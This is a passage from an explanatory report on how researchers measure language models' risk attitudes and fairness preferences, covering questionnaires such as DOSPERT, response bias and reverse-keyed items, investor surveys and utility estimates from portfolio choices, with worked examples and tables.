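# Consistency of language models' risk and fairness choices across domains, wordings and languages

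## What risk attitude, fairness preference and consistency mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. People ask these models for advice about money, medicine and much else, so developers, auditors and social scientists want to know what a model tends to choose when a choice is risky or when there is not enough of something for everyone. Most of them borrow tests from psychology and economics, score the model's answers and report, for example, that it is risk-averse or favours the young over the old.

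A report that describes a model by its score on a risk or fairness test treats the score as a trait, meaning a disposition that shows in the same direction across different items, tasks and settings. But the score may instead depend on how the test presents its questions. A difference in answers that comes from a question's presentation rather than its content is called a prompt artifact. For example, a model that looks cautious under one wording may look bold under another.

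### Risk attitude and fairness preference

Risk attitude is how much expected gain a chooser will give up, either to avoid uncertainty or to gamble. Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond money*, offered people choices such as a guaranteed $5 or a gamble with a 50% chance of $16 and a 50% chance of nothing. The gamble's expected value, its average payout over many plays, is 0.5 × $16 = $8. Someone who takes the $5 gives up $3 of expected gain for certainty, so that choice is risk-averse. A risk-neutral chooser takes whichever option has the higher expected value. A risk-seeking chooser would still gamble if the prize fell to $9, even though the expected value would then be $4.50, less than the guaranteed $5.

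A single choice between a sure $5 and a 50% chance of a prize shows which option someone prefers, but not how much risk they will accept. To measure that, researchers vary the prize until the chooser is indifferent. If that happens at a prize of $20, the gamble is worth $10 on average, twice the sure amount, and the chooser's risk premium is 100%. The risk premium is the extra expected value, as a percentage of the sure amount, that makes the gamble as attractive as the sure amount. A premium of zero means the chooser is risk-neutral, and a negative premium means they are risk-seeking. Economists can model the same behaviour with a curved utility function. If *x* dollars are worth √*x* to somebody, a gamble for $16 is worth ½√16 = 2 and the sure $5 is worth √5 ≈ 2.24, so they prefer the sure $5. They are indifferent when the prize is $20, because ½√20 = √5.

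Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, separate risk perception, which is how risky an activity seems to a person, from risk attitude, which is how willing that person is to take on perceived risk. A skydiver who trusts the equipment may dislike risk as much as anyone. Similarly, when a model accepts a gamble in one area of life and refuses it in another, the difference may come from its risk attitude or from its estimate of the risk.

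A fairness preference is a tendency to favour some ways of dividing goods or burdens between people over others, such as equal shares or lotteries. Suppose two patients, aged 30 and 70, need a kidney and the hospital has one. Someone who wants the organ to add as many years of life as possible gives it to the younger patient. Someone who thinks both have an equal claim tosses a coin, and someone who puts the worst-off first gives it to whoever is sicker. Bioethicists defend all of these principles, as *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes, so no choice here can be marked as correct. Some researchers use the word more narrowly, including Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), who define fairness in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* as treating people alike whatever their group, identity or past actions. "Fairness" scores from two studies can therefore measure different things.

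### Four kinds of test

In Blais and Weber's version of the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), a questionnaire, respondents rate how likely they would be to do each of 30 risky things, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The items cover five domains, or areas of life: ethical, financial, health and safety, social, and recreational. They include investing 10% of one's annual income in a new business and taking a weekend skydiving class. Each domain's score is the sum of its ratings, and a higher score means more risk taking.

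DOSPERT is a self-report measure that asks respondents what they are like or would do, whereas lottery choices are a behavioural task in which respondents choose between options. Reeck and colleagues created 120 different choices by combining five sure amounts, three probabilities of winning and eight ratios between the gamble's expected value and the sure amount. They also switched the sides on which the two options appeared, so that a habit of picking the left-hand option would not be mistaken for caution.

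Value-laden survey questions ask for a position on an issue where people's values differ. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked models 8,000 such questions on more than 300 topics, from Thanksgiving to euthanasia.

In a triage dilemma, care is scarce and the respondent decides who gets it. Hu and colleagues had cognitive scientists write 62 such scenarios, each with a background story, a question and several defensible answers. The writers labelled the answers as high or low on one or more of six attributes. These include fairness, with six scenarios, and risk aversion, with eight, which is little evidence for judging a model. *ALIGN* (2025) presents a scenario in which a thief and the person who tried to stop the theft are both injured, the thief more severely. By default, the model treated the thief first and cited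 the severity of the injuries. When prompted to reward good conduct, it treated the other patient first.

### How a model answers

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*). After a lottery question, it might give "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" a probability of 0.3. The software then either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or always takes the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. A setting called temperature (*T*) controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to one. In this example, the model answers "A" in 70% of runs at *T* = 1 and in about 84% at *T* = 0.5. As *T* approaches 0, it almost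 always answers "A".

Greedy decoding hides whether a model's preference is slight or overwhelming. Researchers can find out by sampling the answer many times or by reading the probabilities directly. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) read the probabilities for both questionnaires and risk tasks in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of "A" depends on what it wrote, so an evaluator who wants the overall rate has to sample whole responses.

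A model has no access to earlier conversations unless a developer has added a memory feature. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave every questionnaire item in a fresh session, so no answer could influence the next. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation, because the people in the original human studies could remember theirs. Both methods are reasonable, but they measure different things. A model that has access to its earlier answers can match them, so agreement between its answers is then poor evidence of a disposition.

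Repeated runs of one model also should not be counted as separate respondents. Dickerson and colleagues ran the same 14 kidney choices 60 times on each model, which gives 60 readings of one respondent. About 17% of the human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models, which dated from 2024 and 2025. The human figure mostly reflects disagreement between people, while the model figures reflect variation between runs of the same model. Studying differences between respondents requires many models, and Meyer and colleagues tested 56. Here, as in Ye and colleagues' work, trait words refer only to systematic patterns in a model's output and do not assume that the model feels anything about risk.

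### Four questions inside "consistency"

Researchers who call a model consistent may mean any of four things, and consistency in one sense is weak evidence of consistency in the others.

Repeat disagreement is how often a model gives different answers when the same prompt is run twice. If a model answers "A" 70% of the time and "B" otherwise, two independent runs differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Every other comparison needs this baseline. If an evaluator rewords the question and 42% of the paired answers differ, the rewording may have had no effect.

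Consistency includes giving the same answer when a question is reworded or translated. Moore and colleagues compared answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages. A framing effect is a change of choice when the same outcomes are described differently, for example as lives saved or as lives lost. Translation can also change the meaning of the question. Blais and Weber guarded against this in their French version of DOSPERT by using one translation into French and an independent translation back into English, then comparing versions until no differences in meaning remained.

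Does the model show the same level of caution in another domain? And does it keep its place among other models there? These last two come apart easily. Take three invented models and the share of choices in which each picks the safe option:

| Model | Finance | Medicine | Military command |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 75% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 90% | 20% |

All three are far more cautious in medicine than in finance, but C remains the most cautious and A the least. Keeping the same order while the level changes is called rank-order stability. Between finance and military command, the average stays at 40% but the order reverses. An evaluator who compared only averages would miss that reversal, while comparing only ranks would miss the greater caution in medicine.

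The decision determines whether a model's level or its rank among other models matters. A hospital deciding whether model A is cautious enough for its wards needs to know how cautious A is in medicine, and A's rank is little help. A buyer who wants the most cautious of several models for medical use, but can test them only in finance, needs the ranks in finance to hold in medicine. Checking whether ranks hold takes more than a handful of models, since three models will fall in the same order in two domains by chance one time in six.

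### What would count as a trait

Psychologists test for a trait by checking which measures correlate. Convergent validity means that measures of the same trait correlate. For example, respondents who score as risk-taking on DOSPERT also gamble more in lotteries. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits correlate less. If DOSPERT scores correlated as strongly with talkativeness as with lottery choices, DOSPERT would be measuring something other than risk attitude.

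Consistent answers may come from response bias, a tendency to pick one end of a scale, or one label, regardless of the item's content. Position bias is a form of response bias that favours an option for its label or its place in the list. A respondent who agrees with everything will look consistent on any questionnaire where agreement always counts in the same direction. The remedy is to mix forward-keyed items, on which agreeing means more of the trait, with reverse-keyed items, on which agreeing means less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, so someone who strongly agrees with both is probably not describing their actual level of neuroticism. The equivalent for lotteries is to label the gamble "A" in some problems and "B" in others. These precautions matter because Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the variation between models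 on a standard personality inventory to response bias.

### How consistent people are

People fail even the simplest standard of consistency on risk, so it would be unfair to hold models to it. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk taking, which were self-reports of attitude, behavioural tasks, and counts of real activities such as smoking. On a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no relation and +1 means perfect agreement, the attitude questionnaires correlated with one another at 0.20 on average, the behavioural tasks with one another at 0.08, and the questionnaires with the tasks at 0.06. Rankings of people by their behaviour across the tasks were close to random.

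Frey and colleagues nonetheless found a general factor of risk preference, a single score that helps to predict many of the measures. Their statistical model explained 61% of its explained variation through this factor, which amounts to about 19% of the total variation in the data, out of 31% explained overall. Among 109 people retested after six months, scores on the factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores, which is about as stable as personality measures get. But the factor showed up in the questionnaires and the counts of real activities, and hardly at all in the tasks. People therefore do have something like a risk trait, but lotteries measure it poorly.

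Later evidence mostly supports this. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from 579,114 respondents on 358 different tests of risk taking. The average correlation between measures was 0.17. It was higher among attitude self-reports (0.41) than among behavioural tasks (0.20), and around 0.1 or lower between different kinds of measure. Noisy tests do not seem to be the main reason for the low correlations, since the reliability of the measures accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed. Reeck and colleagues found more hopeful evidence in a sample of 304 people, where a general factor drawn from DOSPERT predicted lottery choices better than the investment items did. Their study is much smaller, though, and even their better statistical model fitted the questionnaire data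 poorly.

*How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) studied financial decisions with larger stakes than laboratory gambles. The 12,752 participants, all employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, chose levels of health, drug, dental, and short-term and long-term disability insurance, and decided how to invest their retirement savings. The rank correlation between domains, which measures whether employees who took more risk than their colleagues in one domain also did so in another, averaged 0.19. It reached 0.59 between short-term and long-term disability insurance, which are nearly the same decision, but was about 0.06 or less between retirement investing and any of the insurance choices.

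Einav and colleagues do not regard 0.19 as negligible. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as detailed demographic data did. They estimate that just over 30% of employees made six choices that a single risk attitude could explain. That figure reflects only how cautious employees were relative to one another, because the model lets the overall level of caution differ freely between domains. People seem less consistent in their level of caution. Blais and Weber found that their respondents' risk taking varied about seven times as much across the five DOSPERT domains as it did from one person to another.

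This report covers no comparable set of measures for fairness choices, but the human studies of kidney allocation that *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* cites found that individuals' answers were diverse and unstable. Inconsistency alone therefore does not distinguish models from people. If a model's questionnaire score fails to predict its lottery choices, or its caution differs between medicine and finance, it is behaving like most human respondents.

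## Giving models risk questionnaires and separating trait from response bias

Risk questionnaires are easy to run on a model. The evaluator asks for one number per item and gets a precise-looking total to compare across models.

### An early result: stable risk scores

*Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used a 50-item version of DOSPERT with ten items per domain. Models rated how likely they were to do things such as smoke a pack of cigarettes a day, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The paper reports totals as percentages of the 250-point maximum, so a model that answers 1 to every item scores 20, and one that answers 3 ("not sure") to every item scores 60.

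Six models each answered the questionnaire five times with the same prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total scores stayed between 38 and 40, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's between 54.8 and 55.6. Even the least consistent model, Llama 3.2-3B, stayed between 58 and 64. Only ERNIE 3.5 and Moonshot-v1 had overlapping ranges. Zeng and colleagues concluded that models have relatively stable and distinct risk profiles, which they called "risk personalities".

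They then compared twelve models across the five domains, using one run of the questionnaire for each. These are five of the twelve:

| Model | Total | Social | Recreational | Financial | Health and safety | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.4 | 64 | 52 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45.6 | 66 | 66 | 46 | 28 | 22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.0 | 68 | 78 | 60 | 32 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.4 | 60 | 74 | 78 | 44 | 26 |
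| Llama 3.2-3B | 61.2 | 68 | 80 | 80 | 52 | 26 |

All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the reasoning behind them is still common, and the table shows some of its problems. Llama 3.2-3B, the "most adventurous" model, gave an average rating of 3.06, which is barely above "not sure". Five of the twelve models scored 20 in the ethical domain because they gave all ten items the lowest rating, so the questionnaire cannot distinguish between them there.

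To get finer distinctions, Zeng and colleagues wrote 106 more items about ethical violations, such as falsifying time records, with a seven-point scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to answer. Vicuna-7B had the highest ethical score on both DOSPERT and the new items. ERNIE 3.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo switched order, so which of them appears more scrupulous depends on the items used. ERNIE 3.5 gave the lowest possible ratings on DOSPERT's ethical items, below GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but scored 31.8 on the new items to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 20.1.

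### Why repeatability is not enough

A model that answers 4 to every question gets the same total every time, but that total carries no information about risk. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number to all 300 items of a personality inventory, including items that contradict one another. These five ranged in size from a Llama model with one billion parameters to TildeOpen with 30 billion.

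More capable models can also give repeatable answers that are not valid measures of anything. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), models played the parts of real Lithuanian employees and answered a 68-item workplace survey 20 times. The study measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated answers agree perfectly. GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all reached 0.93, compared with 0.78 in published studies that tested people twice. The study still concluded that such answers cannot simply replace human survey data.

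A small spread in a model's scores over five runs rules out random answering, but not a bias towards one end of the scale, which would also repeat from run to run. An evaluator needs reverse-keyed items to distinguish that bias from a trait.

DOSPERT has no reverse-keyed items. Frey, Duncan and Weber (2020), in *Scoring Instructions for the DOSPERT Scale*, reverse none of the 30 items before adding up the ratings. A few items contain a negation, such as not returning a wallet with $200 in it, but answering "likely" still counts as risk taking. A reverse-keyed version of the wallet item would be something like "Handing in a wallet you found". The older 40-item form by Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *DOSPERT*, also asks throughout how likely the respondent is to do something, even when that is putting 10% of one's income into government bonds.

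### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

Meyer and colleagues write a respondent's answer to an item as

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a five-point scale. The trait, *θ*, is measured on the same scale. The keying, *k*, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias, *b*, is positive if the respondent leans towards high numbers and negative if they lean towards low ones, and *ε* is noise specific to the item. Because the keying multiplies only the trait, a trait pushes answers to forward and reverse items in opposite directions, while a bias pushes them in the same direction.

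Two invented models answer a risk questionnaire on a five-point scale. Model P has no particular risk attitude (*θ* = 3) but has a response bias that raises its answers by one point (*b* = +1). Model Q is risk-seeking (*θ* = 4) and has no bias.

| Model | Trait *θ* | Bias *b* | Mean answer, forward items | Mean answer, reverse items | Reverse items after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
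| Q | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Evaluators recode reverse-keyed answers so that a high number always means more risk taking. On a five-point scale, they subtract the answer from 6. After recoding, model P scores 4 on the forward items, which looks risk-seeking, and 2 on the reverse items, which looks risk-averse. Model Q scores 4 on both. An evaluator who used only forward items would give the two models the same score.

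With both kinds of item, the two quantities are easy to recover. Call the mean answer to forward items *F* and the mean answer to reverse items *R*, before any recoding. Half the difference gives the trait, and half the sum gives the bias:

estimated *θ* = *m* + ½(*F* − *R*)

estimated *b* = ½(*F* + *R*) − *m*

For P, these come to 3 + ½(4 − 4) = 3 and ½(4 + 4) − 3 = 1. For Q, they come to 3 + ½(4 − 2) = 4 and ½(4 + 2) − 3 = 0.

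Recoding is easy to get wrong. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) had already measured an "agree bias" by subtracting the recoded reverse-item mean from the forward-item mean. On a five-point scale that is *F* − (6 − *R*) = *F* + *R* − 6, or twice the estimate of *b* above. Without recoding, the same subtraction measures the trait instead, giving twice its distance from the midpoint. The workplace-survey audit mistakenly compared people's recoded answers with models' raw ones on 13 reverse-keyed items. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) corrected this, which changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion.

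On DOSPERT, the evaluator has *F* but no *R*, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rating was 1.92 and Llama 3.2-3B's was 3.06. The gap of 1.14 could come from a difference in risk attitude, in how high on the scale each model tends to answer, or both.

A constant lean cannot fully explain those results, because it would raise all five domains equally, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64 on social risks and 20 on ethical ones. The models were clearly reacting to what the items were about, but mostly in the same way as one another and as people. Blais and Weber's respondents also scored highest on social risks (32.6 out of 42) and lowest on ethical ones (16.9). That shared pattern does not help distinguish one model's attitude from another's. However, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on financial than on social risks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the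 opposite. This may be a real difference between the models, though it rests on one run of ten items per domain.

### How much of the difference between models is bias

The two means also show whether trait or bias accounts for more of the variation across a group of respondents. Suppose trait and bias are unrelated across respondents, with variances *σ*θ² and *σ*b², and that there are enough items for the noise to average out. Then *F* and *R* each have variance *σ*θ² + *σ*b². Their covariance is *σ*b² − *σ*θ², because the trait enters *R* with a minus sign. The correlation between them is

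*ρ* = (*σ*b² − *σ*θ²) / (*σ*b² + *σ*θ²)

and the bias share, the fraction of the variation between respondents that comes from bias, is

*σ*b² / (*σ*θ² + *σ*b²) = (1 + *ρ*)/2

If respondents differ only in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, so *ρ* is −1 and the bias share is zero. If they differ only in bias, *ρ* is +1 and the share is 100%.

Meyer and colleagues applied this to the IPIP-NEO-300, a personality inventory whose five traits each have 40% to 60% reverse-keyed items. They gave it to 46 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and ten proprietary ones, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Depending on the trait, the correlation between forward and reverse means ran from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. That gives a bias share of 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models. Without the five models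 that gave the same answer to every item, the correlations fall to between +0.55 and +0.74, so by the same formula bias still accounts for more than three quarters of the variation.

These figures come from personality items, so they don't estimate the bias share of a risk questionnaire. For risk, Meyer and colleagues used 24 scales and tasks from the battery that Frey, Pedroni and colleagues had given to 1,507 adults. The five personality traits brought the total to 29 instruments. Some had only forward-keyed items, and others had equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items.

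The next test measured internal consistency, which is how strongly an instrument's items correlate with each other after recoding. Researchers usually take high internal consistency as a sign that the items measure the same thing. The models' consistency depended almost entirely on the share of reverse-keyed items. Across the 29 instruments, that share had a correlation of −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people.

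This follows from the equation. Once recoded, two items with the same keying share both the trait and the bias, so their covariance is *σ*θ² + *σ*b². For two items with opposite keying, it is *σ*θ² − *σ*b². The bias therefore raises the covariance of every pair on an all-forward questionnaire, but on a balanced one its effects roughly cancel across pairs, and the average covariance comes mainly from the trait. The cancellation is not exact because five forward and five reverse items make 20 pairs with the same keying and 25 with opposite keying. Respondents who differed only in bias would therefore produce a slightly negative average correlation.

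The models' results look much like that. The average correlation between items was 0.61 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, but about zero on balanced instruments. Cronbach's alpha, the standard index of internal consistency, was as low as −0.52 on one balanced behavioural task. For a six-item scale, such as one DOSPERT domain, an average correlation of 0.61 corresponds to an alpha of about 0.90, compared with 0.71 to 0.86 across the DOSPERT domains for Blais and Weber's English-speaking respondents. A researcher who saw only the 0.90 would probably conclude that the questionnaire works better on models than on people.

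Meyer and colleagues tested whether this pattern depended on how they gave the questionnaires. They varied whether the models saw earlier items, whether answers were read from generated text or from token probabilities, and the order of the response options. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten combinations they ran and was about the same for small and large models. Reverse-keyed items often contain negations, which models handle unreliably, but excluding negated items from the personality analysis hardly changed the results.

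### Bias on risk instruments and in stronger models

Meyer and colleagues also calculated an index of the average size of each model's bias, ignoring direction. The mean was 0.51 on risk instruments and 0.30 on personality instruments. They suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests, and how people answer them, than about risk instruments. If so, personality results would understate the bias on risk questionnaires.

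The risk figure covers only instruments with both forward- and reverse-keyed items, namely scales of impulsiveness and sensation seeking and two sets of gambles. It excludes DOSPERT, which has no reverse-keyed items, so its response bias cannot be estimated. The evidence against taking DOSPERT scores at face value is therefore indirect. Models are consistent across questionnaires whose items are all forward-keyed, but this consistency disappears when the keying is balanced.

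Choice tasks do not avoid the problem, since position bias can affect them too, and lottery studies have to correct for it.

More capable models show less response bias. On the instruments keyed both ways, the ten proprietary models had a mean bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models. Larger open-weight models had slightly less bias than smaller ones, but the trend was not statistically significant on any of the five personality traits.

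Whether proprietary models are more biased than people depends on the human baseline. The average human profile has a bias of 0.09, and the least biased model has 0.15. But 0.09 is a demanding standard, because averaging over many people cancels out individual biases in opposite directions. Compared with the typical individual, proprietary models had about the same bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. A current proprietary model may therefore be no more biased than an ordinary respondent on some scales, but evaluators can't know which ones without checking.

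New releases also do not necessarily fix such problems. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive models in ten product lines on how well they reproduced human survey data. The newest release did worse than an earlier one in five lines, and it did not do better by more than the noise in any line. Their test was broader than response bias, but a vendor's latest model still needs its own check.

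### What the bias is, and what it leaves open

In the data of Meyer and colleagues, some models lean towards higher answers and others towards lower ones. This is evidence against the idea that models trained to please users simply agree with everything, because a general habit of agreeing would push them all the same way. A model trying to look good would claim to be calm and deny being anxious, which the equation counts as trait rather than bias.

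Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on mostly legal texts and found that they favoured the word "no", whatever it meant. Some prompts offered two neutral labels, such as "valid" and "void", and others asked a yes/no question about the same clause. In English, the models answered "no" between 31% and 203% more often than they chose the equivalent neutral label. When the question became "Do you disagree…?", so that "no" meant the opposite, four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second neutral label. These were classification questions with correct answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to attitudes, but the same bias towards a word would also distort an attitude questionnaire.

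A model's response bias is fairly stable in direction and size within one inventory, so repeating the test does not expose it. The bias varies more between questionnaires and tasks, which is why an evaluator should not estimate *b* on a personality inventory and subtract it from a DOSPERT score.

Models could still have risk attitudes, because the bias share describes only differences between models. If developers had trained every model to be equally cautious, *σ*θ² would be close to zero and the bias share close to 100%, even though each model had a definite attitude. Meyer and colleagues' data partly counter this objection, because most models' estimated personality traits lay near the midpoint of the scale rather than together at one end. But those data concern personality, and a separate test would be needed to show whether models share a strong caution about risk.

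The equation also has no term for a model's stable reactions to particular items. If a model is always willing to gamble on horses and never on shares, that consistent difference counts as noise. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for such reactions by having ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how arousing or moral a word is. Each model rated each word five times. They divided the variation in ratings into four parts: what all models agree on about a word, each model's general lean, each model's particular reaction to a word, and noise between repeats. The particular reactions made up 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other scales than from other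 models' deviations.

Models therefore differ in ways that response bias cannot explain. The 16.9% is a share of all variation in word ratings, while the 10–19% that trait accounts for in the personality data is a share of the variation between models, so the two figures are not comparable. Kriegmair and Wulff did not study risk, and they leave open whether the differences predict what models do. But their result suggests that a model's dispositions consist of many specific reactions instead of a few broad traits. If that is true of risk, a single score is a poor summary even after an evaluator has removed the bias.

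The study by Meyer and colleagues has several limits. It used instruments designed for humans, and an item such as "I like to go to parties" may not mean much for a model. A test built for models could find traits that these tests miss. The models answered only at temperature zero, so the results don't show the spread of answers that users see. The study included ten proprietary models, too few to draw separate conclusions about them, and they answered the risk instruments without reasoning first. Many people now use models that reason before answering, and reasoning could plausibly reduce a lean towards one end of a scale.

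The lottery results should be read with caution. In one set of lotteries, the order of the options was random for people but fixed for models, so the two groups did not take quite the same test. In the other set, the order depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so a model that gambles more when facing losses could appear to favour options listed in a certain position. These problems weaken the comparison for two instruments, but they do not affect the personality results or the pattern across questionnaires.

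### Investor questionnaires

Banks and brokers use short questionnaires to decide how much risk suits a client, and researchers have given these to models too. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, used seven questions from the broker Charles Schwab. Two ask about the time horizon and five about risk tolerance. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1-70B, all released in 2024, completed the questionnaire 100 times each. The prompt began "Suppose you are an individual investor", and in other runs it assigned a more specific persona. These are the average risk scores, where higher means more tolerant of risk:

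| Model | Default | Risk-averse persona | Risk-neutral persona | Risk-seeking persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.7 | 11.4 | 21.7 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.0 | 9.7 | 17.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 19.7 | 9.0 | 21.8 | 38.5 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same default answers in all 100 runs, so its risk attitude would count as perfectly stable by the standard of the 2024 DOSPERT study. But changing one phrase in the prompt moved its score from 9.7 to 34. Prompts that did not mention risk also changed the score, which was 8.1 when the model answered as an individual with below-average wealth and 31.0 when it answered as one with above-average wealth.

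A financial adviser would want a model to make such adjustments, since people with little money can less easily afford to lose it. But the adjustments make the default score hard to interpret, because "an individual investor" is also a persona. Some of the questions also ask for facts that a model has to invent, such as which investments it owns. The default score may therefore reflect each model's idea of a typical investor more than any attitude of its own. Changing a model's questionnaire answers also doesn't guarantee that its choices will change. When Kocielnik and colleagues altered models' internal activity so that the models described themselves as bigger risk-takers, the models did not reliably take more risks in tasks.

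Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, got similar results from the Grable and Lytton scale, a 13-item questionnaire common in financial planning. Six open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters all scored in the "average" band by default, between 22.7 and 27.8. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.9 under cautious prompts and 44.6 under aggressive ones. Scores changed less for models without instruction tuning, which suggests that the size of the change partly depends on how well a model follows instructions.

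One item on that scale shows how a multiple-choice risk score can mix risk tolerance with other reasons for choosing an answer. A game show contestant can take (a) $1,000 in cash, (b) a 50% chance of $5,000, (c) a 25% chance of $10,000 or (d) a 5% chance of $100,000. The answers earn 1, 2, 3 and 4 points for risk tolerance, and their expected values are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000. A risk-neutral model therefore picks (d) and gets the maximum risk score, as does a risk-seeking model or one that tends to pick the last option. Shuffling the options would reveal a tendency to pick the last one. Distinguishing risk-seeking from risk-neutral models requires further questions in which the riskiest option doesn't have the highest expected value.

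## Estimating a risk attitude from lotteries and portfolio choices

In lottery and portfolio tasks, a model picks one of several options instead of answering on a rating scale, and researchers estimate from many picks how much risk it accepts. The estimate is a number with a definite meaning, such as how much extra return the model requires before it takes on extra risk. But it describes the model only if it stays about the same when researchers reorder the options or reword the question.

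### How choices become a number

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between imaginary investment portfolios, two at a time. Each prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely returns spread around their average. The model had to answer with a single letter. Seven of the models were open-weight and five were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. In the main experiment, none of them reasoned before answering. Their developers have since released newer models.

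The study assumes that a portfolio is worth

*V* = *μ* − *βR*, where *R* = *σ*² + *μ*²

Here *μ* is the expected return and *σ* the standard deviation, both in percent. *R* is the average of the squared return. The formula comes from quadratic utility, in which a return of *x* is worth *x* − *βx*², so the average worth is *μ* − *βR*. A positive *β* means risk aversion, zero means risk neutrality, and a negative *β* means risk seeking.

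Take a menu with two portfolios. The safer one returns 8% with a standard deviation of 10%, so *R* = 100 + 64 = 164. The riskier one returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%, so *R* = 900 + 144 = 1,044. They are equally valuable when

8 − 164*β* = 12 − 1,044*β*

which gives *β* = 4/880 ≈ 0.0045. A model with a higher *β* prefers the safer portfolio, and one with a lower *β* prefers the riskier one. The twelve estimates ran from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, so this menu splits the models. Six of them, including GPT-4o mini and both Qwen models, fall on the risky side.

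To estimate *β* more precisely than one menu allows, Buchanan and Foster used 680 menus for the open-weight models and 400 for the proprietary ones. They read the open-weight models' answer scores directly and sampled the proprietary models' answers 20 times per menu.

They also estimated how strongly each model responds to a difference in value. The log-odds of choosing A over B are the natural logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B, so they are zero when the two are equally likely. In the study's model, the log-odds equal *κ*(*V*A − *V*B), and a larger *κ* means more decisive choices. These are the probabilities that the estimates imply for the menu above:

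| Model | Risk aversion *β* | Decisiveness *κ* | Chance of choosing the safer portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.632 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.482 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 54% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.098 | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 | about 70% |

Ministral has the highest *β* of the twelve models, but it chooses the safer portfolio less often than GPT-4o does because its choices are less decisive. A count of safe choices, which many studies use, therefore reflects both risk aversion and decisiveness.

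### Other utility functions

Quadratic utility is convenient, but it has the odd implication that any further increase in return beyond 1/(2*β*), which is 44% for Ministral, makes the chooser worse off. Economists have several alternatives, and the choice of utility function matters most when the stakes change.

The easiest way to compare them is by certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser values as much as a gamble. Under constant relative risk aversion, the certainty equivalent grows in proportion to the prizes. Under constant absolute risk aversion, where *u*(*x*) = −e^(−*αx*), it grows more slowly than the prizes, so a chooser becomes much more cautious relative to the stakes as they rise. The table shows certainty equivalents for a gamble with equal chances of $100 and $200, and for the same gamble with prizes ten times larger.

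| Utility function | $100 or $200 | $1,000 or $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $150 | $1,500 |
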